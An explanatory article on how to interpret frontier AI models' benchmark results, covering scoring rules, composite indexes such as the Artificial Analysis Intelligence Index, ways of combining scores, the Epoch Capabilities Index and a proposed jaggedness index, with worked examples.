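# How to read a frontier AI model's strongest and weakest benchmark results

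## Benchmarks, ranks and capability profiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and independent testers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They test frontier models, the most capable at the time, on dozens of benchmarks, and the results often disagree. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, the model ranked first on a well-known overall ranking but trailed three rivals on knowledge work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Both results can be right, and what the second one means depends on how the testers produced the numbers.

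### From a task to a ranking

The overall ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. One of those tests, AutomationBench-AA, has a simple scoring rule. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model works in simulated copies of office software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and a program then checks the state the model left them in. Some checks are objectives, which the model had to achieve, and others are guardrails, which were true at the start and had to stay true. If the model breaks any guardrail, it scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it met.

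In an invented example, the model has to log a customer's complaint, update that customer's record, post a note to the sales team and email a reply, without changing anyone else's record. It scores 75% if it does the first three but doesn't send the email, and zero if it does all four but also overwrites another customer's record. The model's overall score summarises its results on all 657 tasks in the benchmark.

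Other benchmarks have harsher scoring rules. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and its headline score counts only attempts that meet every criterion. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would get full marks on only about half of its attempts. A score near 50 can therefore reflect quite careful work.

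A rank gives a model's place in the order of scores but not the distances between them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers professional tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law on which as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models. A model that ranks fifteenth on such a test may look weak even though it scores only 3 points below the leader.

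A model's score also depends on the test's harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory. Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf benchmark, sends each model the raw document. Artificial Analysis uses the same 100 tasks but sends extracted text plus images of the pages, and it uses a different model as judge. It warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can also affect rankings. On one test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 twice, at 57% on the "xhigh" setting and 56% on "high". The two entries took first and second place, so the best model from any other company could rank no higher than third.

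A composite index is a single score computed from several benchmarks. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Gemini 4 Carbon topped, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for a quarter of the score.

### Level, scatter and shape

A model's profile is its results across benchmarks, read together. Psychologists developed the vocabulary for profiles decades before these models existed, to describe people's results on a battery of tests. According to *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980), Cattell proposed in 1949 to split the information in a profile into level, scatter and shape. Later writers mostly start from the version in *Assessing similarity between profiles* (Cronbach and Gleser, 1953).

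The level is the mean of the scores in the profile, $\bar{x}$. The scatter is $\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$, where $x_j$ is the score on test $j$. This equals the standard deviation of the profile's scores multiplied by the square root of the number of tests (*Person-Target Profiling*, workshop slides, 2003). The shape is what can still differ between profiles with the same level and scatter, namely which results are high and which are low.

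Here are four models on five tests, with invented numbers. The last row gives the average of forty models that took the same tests.

| | Coding | Maths | Office work | Recall | Clock reading | Level | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 44 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 52 | 48 | 34 | 50 | 20 |
| Model C | 65 | 63 | 61 | 59 | 52 | 60 | 10 |
| Model D | 50 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 76 | 60 | 20 |
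| Average model | 66 | 62 | 58 | 52 | 32 | 54 | 26.7 |

Model B is Model A moved down by ten points. Model C has A's level but half its scatter. All three have the same shape: subtract the level from each score, divide by the scatter, and every one of them comes out as 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.8. Model D has those numbers with the signs reversed, which makes A and D mirror images in the terminology of Davenport and Davison (2012), in *Quantification of Profiles*. (Usage varies a little. Davenport and Davison fold scatter and shape into one thing, "pattern", while Budescu takes shape to be only the rank order of the scores, so that five tests allow 120 shapes, leaving ties aside.)

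A composite index that weighted the five tests equally would give A, C and D the same score of 60. Cronbach and Gleser measured how much two profiles differ by summing the squared differences between corresponding scores. By that measure, A is much closer to B, which scores ten points lower on every test (a distance of 500), than to D, which has the same overall score as A (a distance of 1,600).

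Model A's lowest score, 44 for clock reading, is also its biggest lead over the average model, which scores 32. A is 12 points ahead there, compared with 6 on recall and 4 each on coding, maths and office work. Someone looking only at A's own scores might call clock reading its weakness. *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, an article on human personality profiles, warns that people easily misinterpret a profile unless they separate the average profile from the individual's deviations from it.

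### Ability, behaviour and the quality of the test

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, but some measure what it tends to do, and a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to test how many facts a model gets right and what it does when it lacks the answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly when it could have declined. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 53 right and about 41 wrong, and it declined or gave a partial answer on only about 6.

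Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, counts both for a reason. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that if wrong answers carry no penalty, models and the labs that train them have an incentive to attempt every question. A model can also achieve an impressively low hallucination rate by declining to answer. In one of the Artificial Analysis tables, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%. Greater knowledge can hardly explain this result; the model presumably declines nearly every question it cannot answer correctly.

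The two kinds of measure are easy to mix up. The Tom's Hardware headline calls Gemini 4 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon ranked first on a net score that also rewards correct answers. Artificial Analysis puts its hallucination rate at 11%, higher than the 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Psychologists have long separated the two kinds of measure. The testing textbook whose contents Rosner and Cronbach list has one part on "tests of ability" and another on "measures of typical response".

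Psychologists use two more terms, reliability and construct validity, to describe how good a test is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than error. If the scores of many models have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100, and 20 of that comes from lucky guesses and unlucky runs, the reliability is 0.8. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

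A test can be reliable without being valid. HLE-Diamond, another part of the Artificial Analysis index, has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and 272 of them come with an image. A model that cannot take images as input gets only the words, and Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. Such a model will lose much the same marks every time anyone runs the test, so the result is reliable. As a measure of the model's reasoning or knowledge it could be as much as 27 points too low. (For a customer whose work is full of diagrams the penalty might be quite fair. Validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.)

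### Who reads a profile

A company choosing a model for one job needs the scores on the few tests closest to that job and can ignore most of the rest. For reading photographs of dials and gauges, the table above points to Model D, which scores 76 to Model A's 44, although their plain averages are equal. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for such buyers. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the finance and accounting index gives 30% of its weight to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

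A developer looking for faults cares about the shape of a model's profile, and above all about how it changes from one version to the next. If Model C were the successor of Model A, clock reading would have gone up by 8 points and coding down by 5, but the overall score would still be 60. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend roughly this use of profiles in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* ("jaggedness" is the usual word for uneven ability). They suggest that developers compute profiles at several stages of development to see how different training methods and data affect them. They think some kinds of training may well make a profile more uneven by pushing a model towards specific goals.

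Someone judging risk has to look at a model's strongest results. A model that could find and exploit flaws in other people's software would be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else, so a modest average or a bad score for clock reading is no reassurance. Morris and colleagues similarly write that spikes in some abilities may emerge while other abilities lag. Google claimed that Gemini 4 Carbon had wide leads over other models in cybersecurity, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported that only selected cyber-defence companies would get the model at first. Those cybersecurity results matter far more to a decision about access than a one-point lead on a composite index.

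These readers may want different tests in the profile. Morris and colleagues suggest that profiles for people deciding whether a model suits a task cover practical skills such as writing and coding, and that profiles for policymakers be based on what people actually use models for.

### Four explanations of an extreme result

When a model does far better or worse on one benchmark than on the others, the difference may have any of four causes.

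1. The way someone combined or scaled the scores. Model A's 44 for clock reading is 16 points below its own level, but the average model drops by 22 on the same test, so the numbers on that test simply run low. Conversions can have the same effect. AA-Briefcase, the largest knowledge-work test in the Artificial Analysis index, produces an Elo rating, a number worked out from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. To fit it into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 therefore goes in as 25 out of 100, which does not mean that the model failed three tasks in four.

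2. Chance. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out software tasks by typing commands, has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each of them three times. One task is worth about 1.5 points. Two tasks that happened to go badly in all three runs would cost a model 3 points, as much as separates the top 15 models on some of the professional tests that Stanford HAI describes.

3. A fault in the test. Some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Sometimes the test questions have found their way into a model's training data, which inflates its score. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks that put the share of invalid questions at between 2% and 42%, with the worst figure for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Those percentages need some care, because the chart of them carries the label "Precision@50". That normally means the share of bad questions among the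 50 that a screening method ranks as most suspect, and the rate across a whole test could be a good deal lower.

4. A real strength or weakness. Stanford HAI puts a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, by Google's Gemini Deep Think, beside a clock-reading test on which the best model got 50.1% and humans 90.1%. The clock figure belongs to whichever model came top, so the pair describes the field better than it describes any one model's profile. Still, a gap of 40 points to ordinary human performance is hard to put down to bad luck.

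More than one of these causes can affect the same result. If a score is ten points low, faulty questions might account for four of those points, an unlucky run for three, and the model itself for only three.

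## How an overall score is built and how much one bad result costs

A model that scores ten points lower on one benchmark loses between half a point and one and a half points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, depending on that benchmark's weight. With another way of combining the scores, the same bad result could lower the overall score far more, or not at all.

### The weights

Version 5.0.1 of the index, current in November 2026, is a plain weighted average. The index is $\sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the model's score on component $j$, from 0 to 100, and $w_j$ is the component's weight. The weights add up to 1. Nine benchmarks make up the ten components, because AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, counts once for accuracy and once for 100 minus the hallucination rate. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis, as do the best scores, which it published with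 version 5.0 on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Best score on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% | 1812 Elo (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out routine work in office software | 5% | 78 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 5% | 33 (Muse Wonder Full) |
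| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software to its maintainers' standard | 15% | 46 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software tasks by typing commands | 10% | 67 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks by typing commands | 15% | 63 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 72 (GPT-6 Astra) |
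| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, or decline to answer | 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination | 48 net (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% | 68 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

A component with a 5% weight can lower the overall score by at most 5 points, and only if the model's score on it falls from 100 to zero. If a model's hallucination rate rises from 28% to 88%, its non-hallucination score falls from 72 to 12 and the index falls by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points, which was the gap between first and third place when version 5.0 came out. For Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate was 88%, a rate of 28% would have meant about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 41, a difference that anyone using the model to look up facts would notice within minutes.

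Single tasks differ even more in how much they affect the overall score. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so each problem is worth a quarter of a point, and a model that fails four more of them on every attempt loses a point. A model would have to miss 300 more of AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions to lose a point through accuracy. The CritPt physics problems are also hard by design, because Artificial Analysis started with 70 and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, which would be about 84% on all 70 if it also solved the other 30.

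On AA-Briefcase, judges compare the files that two models produced for the same task, and a program checks which of them met more of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5's Elo rating of 1812 goes into the index as (1812 − 500) / 2,000, or 65.6 out of 100. Ratings below 500 count as zero, and ratings above 2,500 count as 100. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, a model's rating must change by 133 Elo points to move the index by one point. The choice of a range from 500 to 2,500 matters as much as the weight, since halving the range's width would double the effect of every Elo gap.

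This averaging keeps the leaders' overall scores close together. On 27 October, a model that matched the best score on each of the nine benchmarks would have scored about 61 overall. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, about 3 points less, even though it had the best score on only three benchmarks.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

The day after version 5.0 came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with a score of 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Carbon came first on four of the nine benchmarks: HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA. Together, these four carry 45% of the weight.

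On AA-Briefcase it had 1609 Elo, behind xAI's Grok 4.7 (1638), Meta's Muse Wonder (1659) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678). The press reports mentioned these three rivals in knowledge work, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also scored higher, at 1812.

This result lowered Carbon's index score only slightly. Carbon trails Kimi by 69 Elo points, which is worth 3.5 points on the component and about half a point on the index. It trails Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 203 Elo points, which is worth only 1.5 points on the index. Kimi's overall score was 46, so its lead in this one kind of work did little to close the gap to Carbon.

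The difference of half a point or a point and a half reflects a meaningful underlying gap. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 203 points lower should win about one comparison in four, though this is only a rough guide because AA-Briefcase uses a modified formula. A firm that wants finished reports and spreadsheets could sensibly pick Sonnet over the model at the top of the index.

Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 depended on its lower hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis puts at 11%, against 50% for Opus. Carbon therefore scored 89 and Opus 50 on non-hallucination, which makes up 5% of the index. That difference is worth 1.95 points, about twice Carbon's lead. Opus seems to have answered more questions correctly. Its net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies an accuracy of about 65%, against Carbon's 58%, which gained Opus about 0.7 points. If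 the index had left out non-hallucination and increased the other weights in proportion, Opus would have finished about a point ahead.

The order of the top two therefore depended on whether an index of "intelligence" should include a measure of behaviour, and how much weight it should get. I would not call either answer wrong, but a reader who cares only about what a model can do should rank Opus 5.5 first on these numbers, or call it a tie.

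Carbon fell from first place to fourth or lower in three weeks. By 8 November version 5.0.1 was in use, and Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) recorded scores of 60 for Carbon and 59 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS. On 18 November Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's next model third at 61, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

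Oddly, Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at the "high" effort setting but 28.0% at "xhigh", where it reasons for longer. That 5.4-point drop lowers its index score by only about a quarter of a point.

### Other ways of combining scores

In an arithmetic mean, weighted or not, a strong result offsets a weak one at a fixed rate, unlike in other methods. For example, suppose an uneven model scores 90, 90 and 10 on three tests, while an even model scores 60 on all three (these scores are invented).

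| Method | Uneven model (90, 90, 10) | Even model (60, 60, 60) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63 | 60 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 | Even |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | Uneven |
| Win rate | 67% | 33% | Uneven |

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, here $\sqrt[3]{90 \times 90 \times 10} \approx 43$. A low score reduces it more than it reduces the arithmetic mean. If the uneven model improved from 10 to 20 on its worst test, its geometric mean would rise by 11 points, but improving from 90 to 100 on one of its best would add only 1.5. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3.3 either way. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

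That severity makes sense when a job needs all the abilities at once. Suppose the three scores are the chances of getting through three steps of one task, and failing any step ruins the result. The uneven model then succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8% of the time, and the even model 22%. The arithmetic mean suits someone whose work consists of separate jobs, split equally among the three kinds. For that person, the uneven model completes more work, 63 jobs in 100 against 60.

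The two means also react differently to the choice of scale. Multiplying every model's score on one test by the same number can change the order of the arithmetic means but never that of the geometric means. Adding the same number to every model's score can change only the order of the geometric means. The AA-Briefcase conversion subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, and both numbers are arbitrary. Because Artificial Analysis uses an arithmetic mean, the 2,000 can affect the ranking but the 500 can't, as long as no model hits the limits. If it used a geometric mean, the 500 could affect the ranking instead.

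Mean rank uses only the order of the models on each test, so it can combine results on different scales, such as percentages, Elo ratings and times in minutes. But it discards the size of the gaps between models. The uneven model's mean rank would still be 1.33 if it scored 59 on its worst test instead of 10.

Mean rank can also reverse the order of two models when other models are added, even if the original two models' scores stay the same. If we add two models to the example, one with scores of 50, 50 and 40 and the other with 40, 40 and 30, both do worse than the even model on every test. But they beat the uneven model on the third test and push it down to fourth place, so its mean rank goes from 1.33 to 2. The even model stays at 1.67 and is now ahead.

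Win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. If every model took every test and each comparison counts equally, win rate puts the models in the same order as mean rank, so it produces the same reversal. With four models, the even one wins 78% of its comparisons and the uneven one 67%. Comparing two models only with each other avoids this, since the uneven model still beats the even one on two tests out of three. But with three or more models, head-to-head results can form a cycle, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

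Economists know these problems from voting theory. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. It examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, all from before the current generation of models. The more the ranking of models differed from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for index designers because varied tasks are the reason to have an index. A buyer would learn little more from nine tests that ranked models the same way than from one.

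Rankings based on human votes can differ greatly from rankings based on test scores. On Arena, a site where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, Souissi found GPT-6 Astra in 36th place in early November, although it was third on the Artificial Analysis index. Muse Wonder was eighth on the index and third on Arena, while Carbon was first on both. The method of combining results can't explain all the differences between the two rankings, because the questions and judges also differ.

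### The Epoch Capabilities Index and missing scores

A plain average also needs a full set of scores. Few old models have results on new benchmarks, and few testers run new models on old ones. If a model has been tested only on easy benchmarks, its average will look too good.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows a logistic curve:

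$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The predicted score approaches 100% as capability rises further above difficulty, and zero as it falls further below. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the predicted score changes with capability. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

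A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers.

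Missing scores drop out of the sum. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Shared benchmarks link the remaining models, much as common opponents link chess players who have never played each other.

Suppose one model scores 88% on a test of difficulty 1, another scores 27% on a test of difficulty 3, and both tests have a slope of 2. (A real model would need more tests.) Solving the formula for capability gives $1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.88/0.12)\approx 2.0$ for the first model and $3+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.27/0.73)\approx 2.5$ for the second, so the second model is more capable despite its lower score.

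The more tests a model has taken, the less one outlying score moves its estimated capability. Suppose a model takes ten tests, each with a slope of 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's capability, so it should score 50% on all of them. It scores 50% on nine and 20% on the tenth. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are held fixed, the best fit lowers the model's estimated capability by 0.06. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 a year, so that drop equals a little over a month of progress. With only four tests, the same miss would lower the estimate by 0.15, or more than three months of progress.

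The effect of a miss also depends on where on the curve it happens. If the formula had predicted 95% on the tenth test and the model got 65%, the miss would again be 30 points, but the capability estimate would fall by only about 0.013. Near the top of the curve, large changes in capability barely alter the predicted score, so lowering the estimate would do little to bring the prediction closer to 65%. On the Artificial Analysis index, a 30-point miss lowers the overall score by the same amount whatever the expected score was.

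If few other models have taken the benchmark, the program may account for part of a bad score by raising its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty instead of lowering the model's overall score. This is most likely with new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates overstate the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

The ECI's makers don't have to set weights, but they still choose the benchmarks. If a third of the tests were about mathematics, mathematical ability would strongly affect every model's estimated capability. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is not true but chose for simplicity. Whatever that number fails to explain is left in the residuals, the actual scores minus the predicted ones, so a bad result that barely moves the index can still be seen there.

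### What a new version changes

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index, mostly because models have become too good at the old ones. In June 2026 it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and gave more weight to tests with private questions, which developers can't train their models on (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three tests of longer, multi-step work made up half the score in the June version. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had removed all three or replaced them with successors.

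Version 5.0 was an especially large change, with new or revised benchmarks making up 65% of its weight. On 30 September, under version 4.3, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model level with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, the two models were 7 points apart.

| Model | Version 4.3, 30 September | Version 5.0, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |
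| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |

The new tests suited OpenAI's models better than Google's. Nothing in the table suggests that Astra had become more capable in October or that Argon had become less capable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a steeper fall, which likewise doesn't suggest that the model became less capable. It led the index with 66 on 1 September, under version 4.1.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). In a table of version 5.0 scores from Google DeepMind, it has 49.

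Comparing scores from different versions can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. Carbon's 59 is 6 points higher than the 53 Argon had at its release, but on version 5.0, the only version on which both have scores, the gain is 9 points.

A change to the index can also change the gap between groups of models. The best open-weights model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, though its developer had promised the download and not yet released it. Its scores on HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt account for about 8.5 of the 12 points between it and Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index, Kimi scored higher than every other model. The gap grew mainly because the index measured different things, so the two figures shouldn't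 be read as a trend in which open models suddenly fell behind.

Effort settings also affect scores more in the new version, so a score reported without its effort setting is even harder to interpret. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 points to 20, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

Small grading corrections can change scores even when the tests stay the same. For version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt with a more robust grader, which is probably why Carbon and Opus 5.5 each gained a point. An earlier correction was to SciCode, a scientific programming test whose grader had been failing correct programs that took longer than a minute to run.

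Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index to compare models over time on one continuous scale. The ECI also allows comparisons over time, because it can add a hard new benchmark without discarding the old ones. Within the Intelligence Index, scores are safe to compare only if they come from the same version and their effort settings are stated.

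## Putting different results on one scale

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculated these scores from results on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, where the model's total is 26.0. The scores alone don't show that the model is good at office work, poor at science, or strong or weak in any other category, because the four categories use different tests with different scoring rules.

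Other models' scores help put a model's results on one scale. If one model had matched the best score on every benchmark when version 5.0 came out, it would have had about 62 for knowledge work, 63 for general, 54 for coding and 67 for science. Mistral Large 4 is 21, 32, 36 and 54 points below those figures. Science still looks weakest and knowledge work strongest. Its raw coding score is 13 points below its general score but only about 4 points further from the best, because the leaders also score lower on coding.

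The best scores are a harsh standard for a model with a total of 26, and a low science score may be normal for models near its level. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* offers some evidence of this, with category scores from an earlier version of the index. Ten open models listed there with both scores, including Mistral Large 3, all did worse in science than in coding. The tests have changed since, so the sizes of those gaps don't carry over.

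### Raw scores

Results on different tests may be in different units. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5* gives the DeepSeek model 84% on AA-LCR (a test of reasoning over long texts), 13% on GDP.pdf, a rating of 1421 on AA-Briefcase and a score of −5 on AA-Omniscience.

Even the two percentages measure different things. GDP.pdf counts only attempts that meet every criterion (about 13 per task). If each criterion is independent of the others, DeepSeek's 13% could mean that it meets about 85% of them, close to its 84% on AA-LCR. On the same assumption, Mistral Medium 3.5's 3% on GDP.pdf would mean that it meets about 76%. DeepSeek therefore scores about four times as high as Mistral under GDP.pdf's rule, but would lead by about 9 points if the score were the share of criteria met.

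### One profile on five scales

Here are invented results for Model E, which took five tests along with 39 other models. The standard scores show how many standard deviations it is from the average, first using the spread of the forty models and then the spread of a group of adults. The last column shows the residual, which is the model's score minus the score expected at its overall level.

| | Raw score | Rank | Standard score against models | Standard score against people | Residual |
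|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 96 | 21st | +0.3 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Coding | 66 | 14th | +0.5 | +2.6 | −9 |
| Recall | 50 | 18th | +0.1 | +2.5 | −5 |
| Clock reading | 54 | 3rd | +1.4 | −3.0 | +16 |
| Research physics | 17 | 4th | +1.5 | +3.0 | +4 |

Model E's weakest result depends on the scale used. It is research physics by raw score, school maths by rank, recall when compared with other models, clock reading when compared with people, and coding by residual.

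Rank is the easiest of these to understand, and it works for any kind of unit. But it ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which matters most when a test is nearly saturated, meaning that most models are close to full marks. Suppose that on school maths five models scored 98, fifteen scored 97, and Model E scored 96. Model E would rank 21st, but one more point would move it up 15 places to joint 6th. On research physics, where the scores are spread out, one more point might move it up one place or none.

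Epoch AI notes that scores near 0% separate models just as poorly. Raschka's ten older models, for example, all score between 0 and 1.8 for "agents", a category in the earlier index, so ranking them on it would be nearly pointless.

Models' scores can also cluster in the middle of a scale. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, an overview page, compared 15 models on indexes for different professions. GPT-6.1 Sol was 3rd in finance and accounting with a score of 56 but only 7th in strategy and operations with 58. The six models in 2nd to 7th place there all had a rounded score of 58. Someone who saw only the ranks might think Sol had a weakness in strategy and operations.

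The same thing happens with Elo ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon is 14th in one Artificial Analysis list, where only 16 points separate 11th place from 15th. Under the standard Elo formula, a 16-point lead means winning about 52 comparisons in 100.

A percentile is a rank adjusted for the number of models tested. Model E beat 19 of the other 39 models on school maths, or 49%, and 37 of them on clock reading, or 95%. Percentiles let readers compare tests taken by different numbers of models, but they hide the gaps between scores, as ranks do. They also depend on which other models are in the list. If a tester added twenty small, weak models, Model E's percentiles would go up while its ranks stayed the same.

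A standard score keeps some information about the gaps between models' scores. On recall, the forty models have a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 10, so Model E's 50 is 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. On school maths, the mean is 94 and the standard deviation is 6, which puts Model E 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. It is above the mean even though half the models scored higher, because a few very low scores pull the mean down.

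Standard scores depend heavily on the reference group. If the ten best models average 60 on recall with a standard deviation of 5, then Model E is 2 standard deviations below their average, which is a clear weakness, even though its result looked ordinary among all forty models. A buyer choosing among the ten best models should use those ten, and someone asking how the model compares with everything on the market should use all forty.

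The residual allows for how good the model is overall. Model E's 66 for coding is 8 points above the average of 58, but models at its overall level usually get 75, because coding results follow overall ability closely. Recall follows it more loosely, so the expected score there is only 55. This is the scale for a developer who wants to know where a model is worse than it ought to be. It says nothing about whether the model is any good, since a weak model can have large positive residuals. (Every model has some negative ones too, and most of them are unremarkable.)

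A residual can be measured in points on a capability index instead of percentage points. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its capabilities index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general one. If a model has 160 for maths and 155 overall, its maths results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Using the index puts residuals from easy and hard benchmarks into the same units, provided the curve Epoch fits to the scores is right.

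Model E ranks third of forty models at reading clocks, but it scores 3 standard deviations below people, who average 90 with a standard deviation of 12. A company deciding whether a model or an employee should read its gauges needs the comparison with people. If it has already decided to use a model, the comparison with other models is more useful.

### The jaggedness index

In the strict sense, "jagged" describes how a model's pattern of results differs from people's. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that people's sense of which tasks are hard was a poor guide to which tasks AI could do. Morris and colleagues define a model as smooth if its high and low results follow the human pattern. Doing worse at research physics than at school maths doesn't make a model jagged, because people do worse at research physics too.

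They propose a jaggedness index with two steps. The first turns the score on each test into a standard score against people and clips it, so that no result counts as more than $C$ standard deviations from the human mean:

$$z'_i=\max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on test $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores. Morris and colleagues use $C=3$ as their example. Without clipping, one test on which a model was far better than any person could outweigh all the others.

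The second step takes the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the $N$ tests:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

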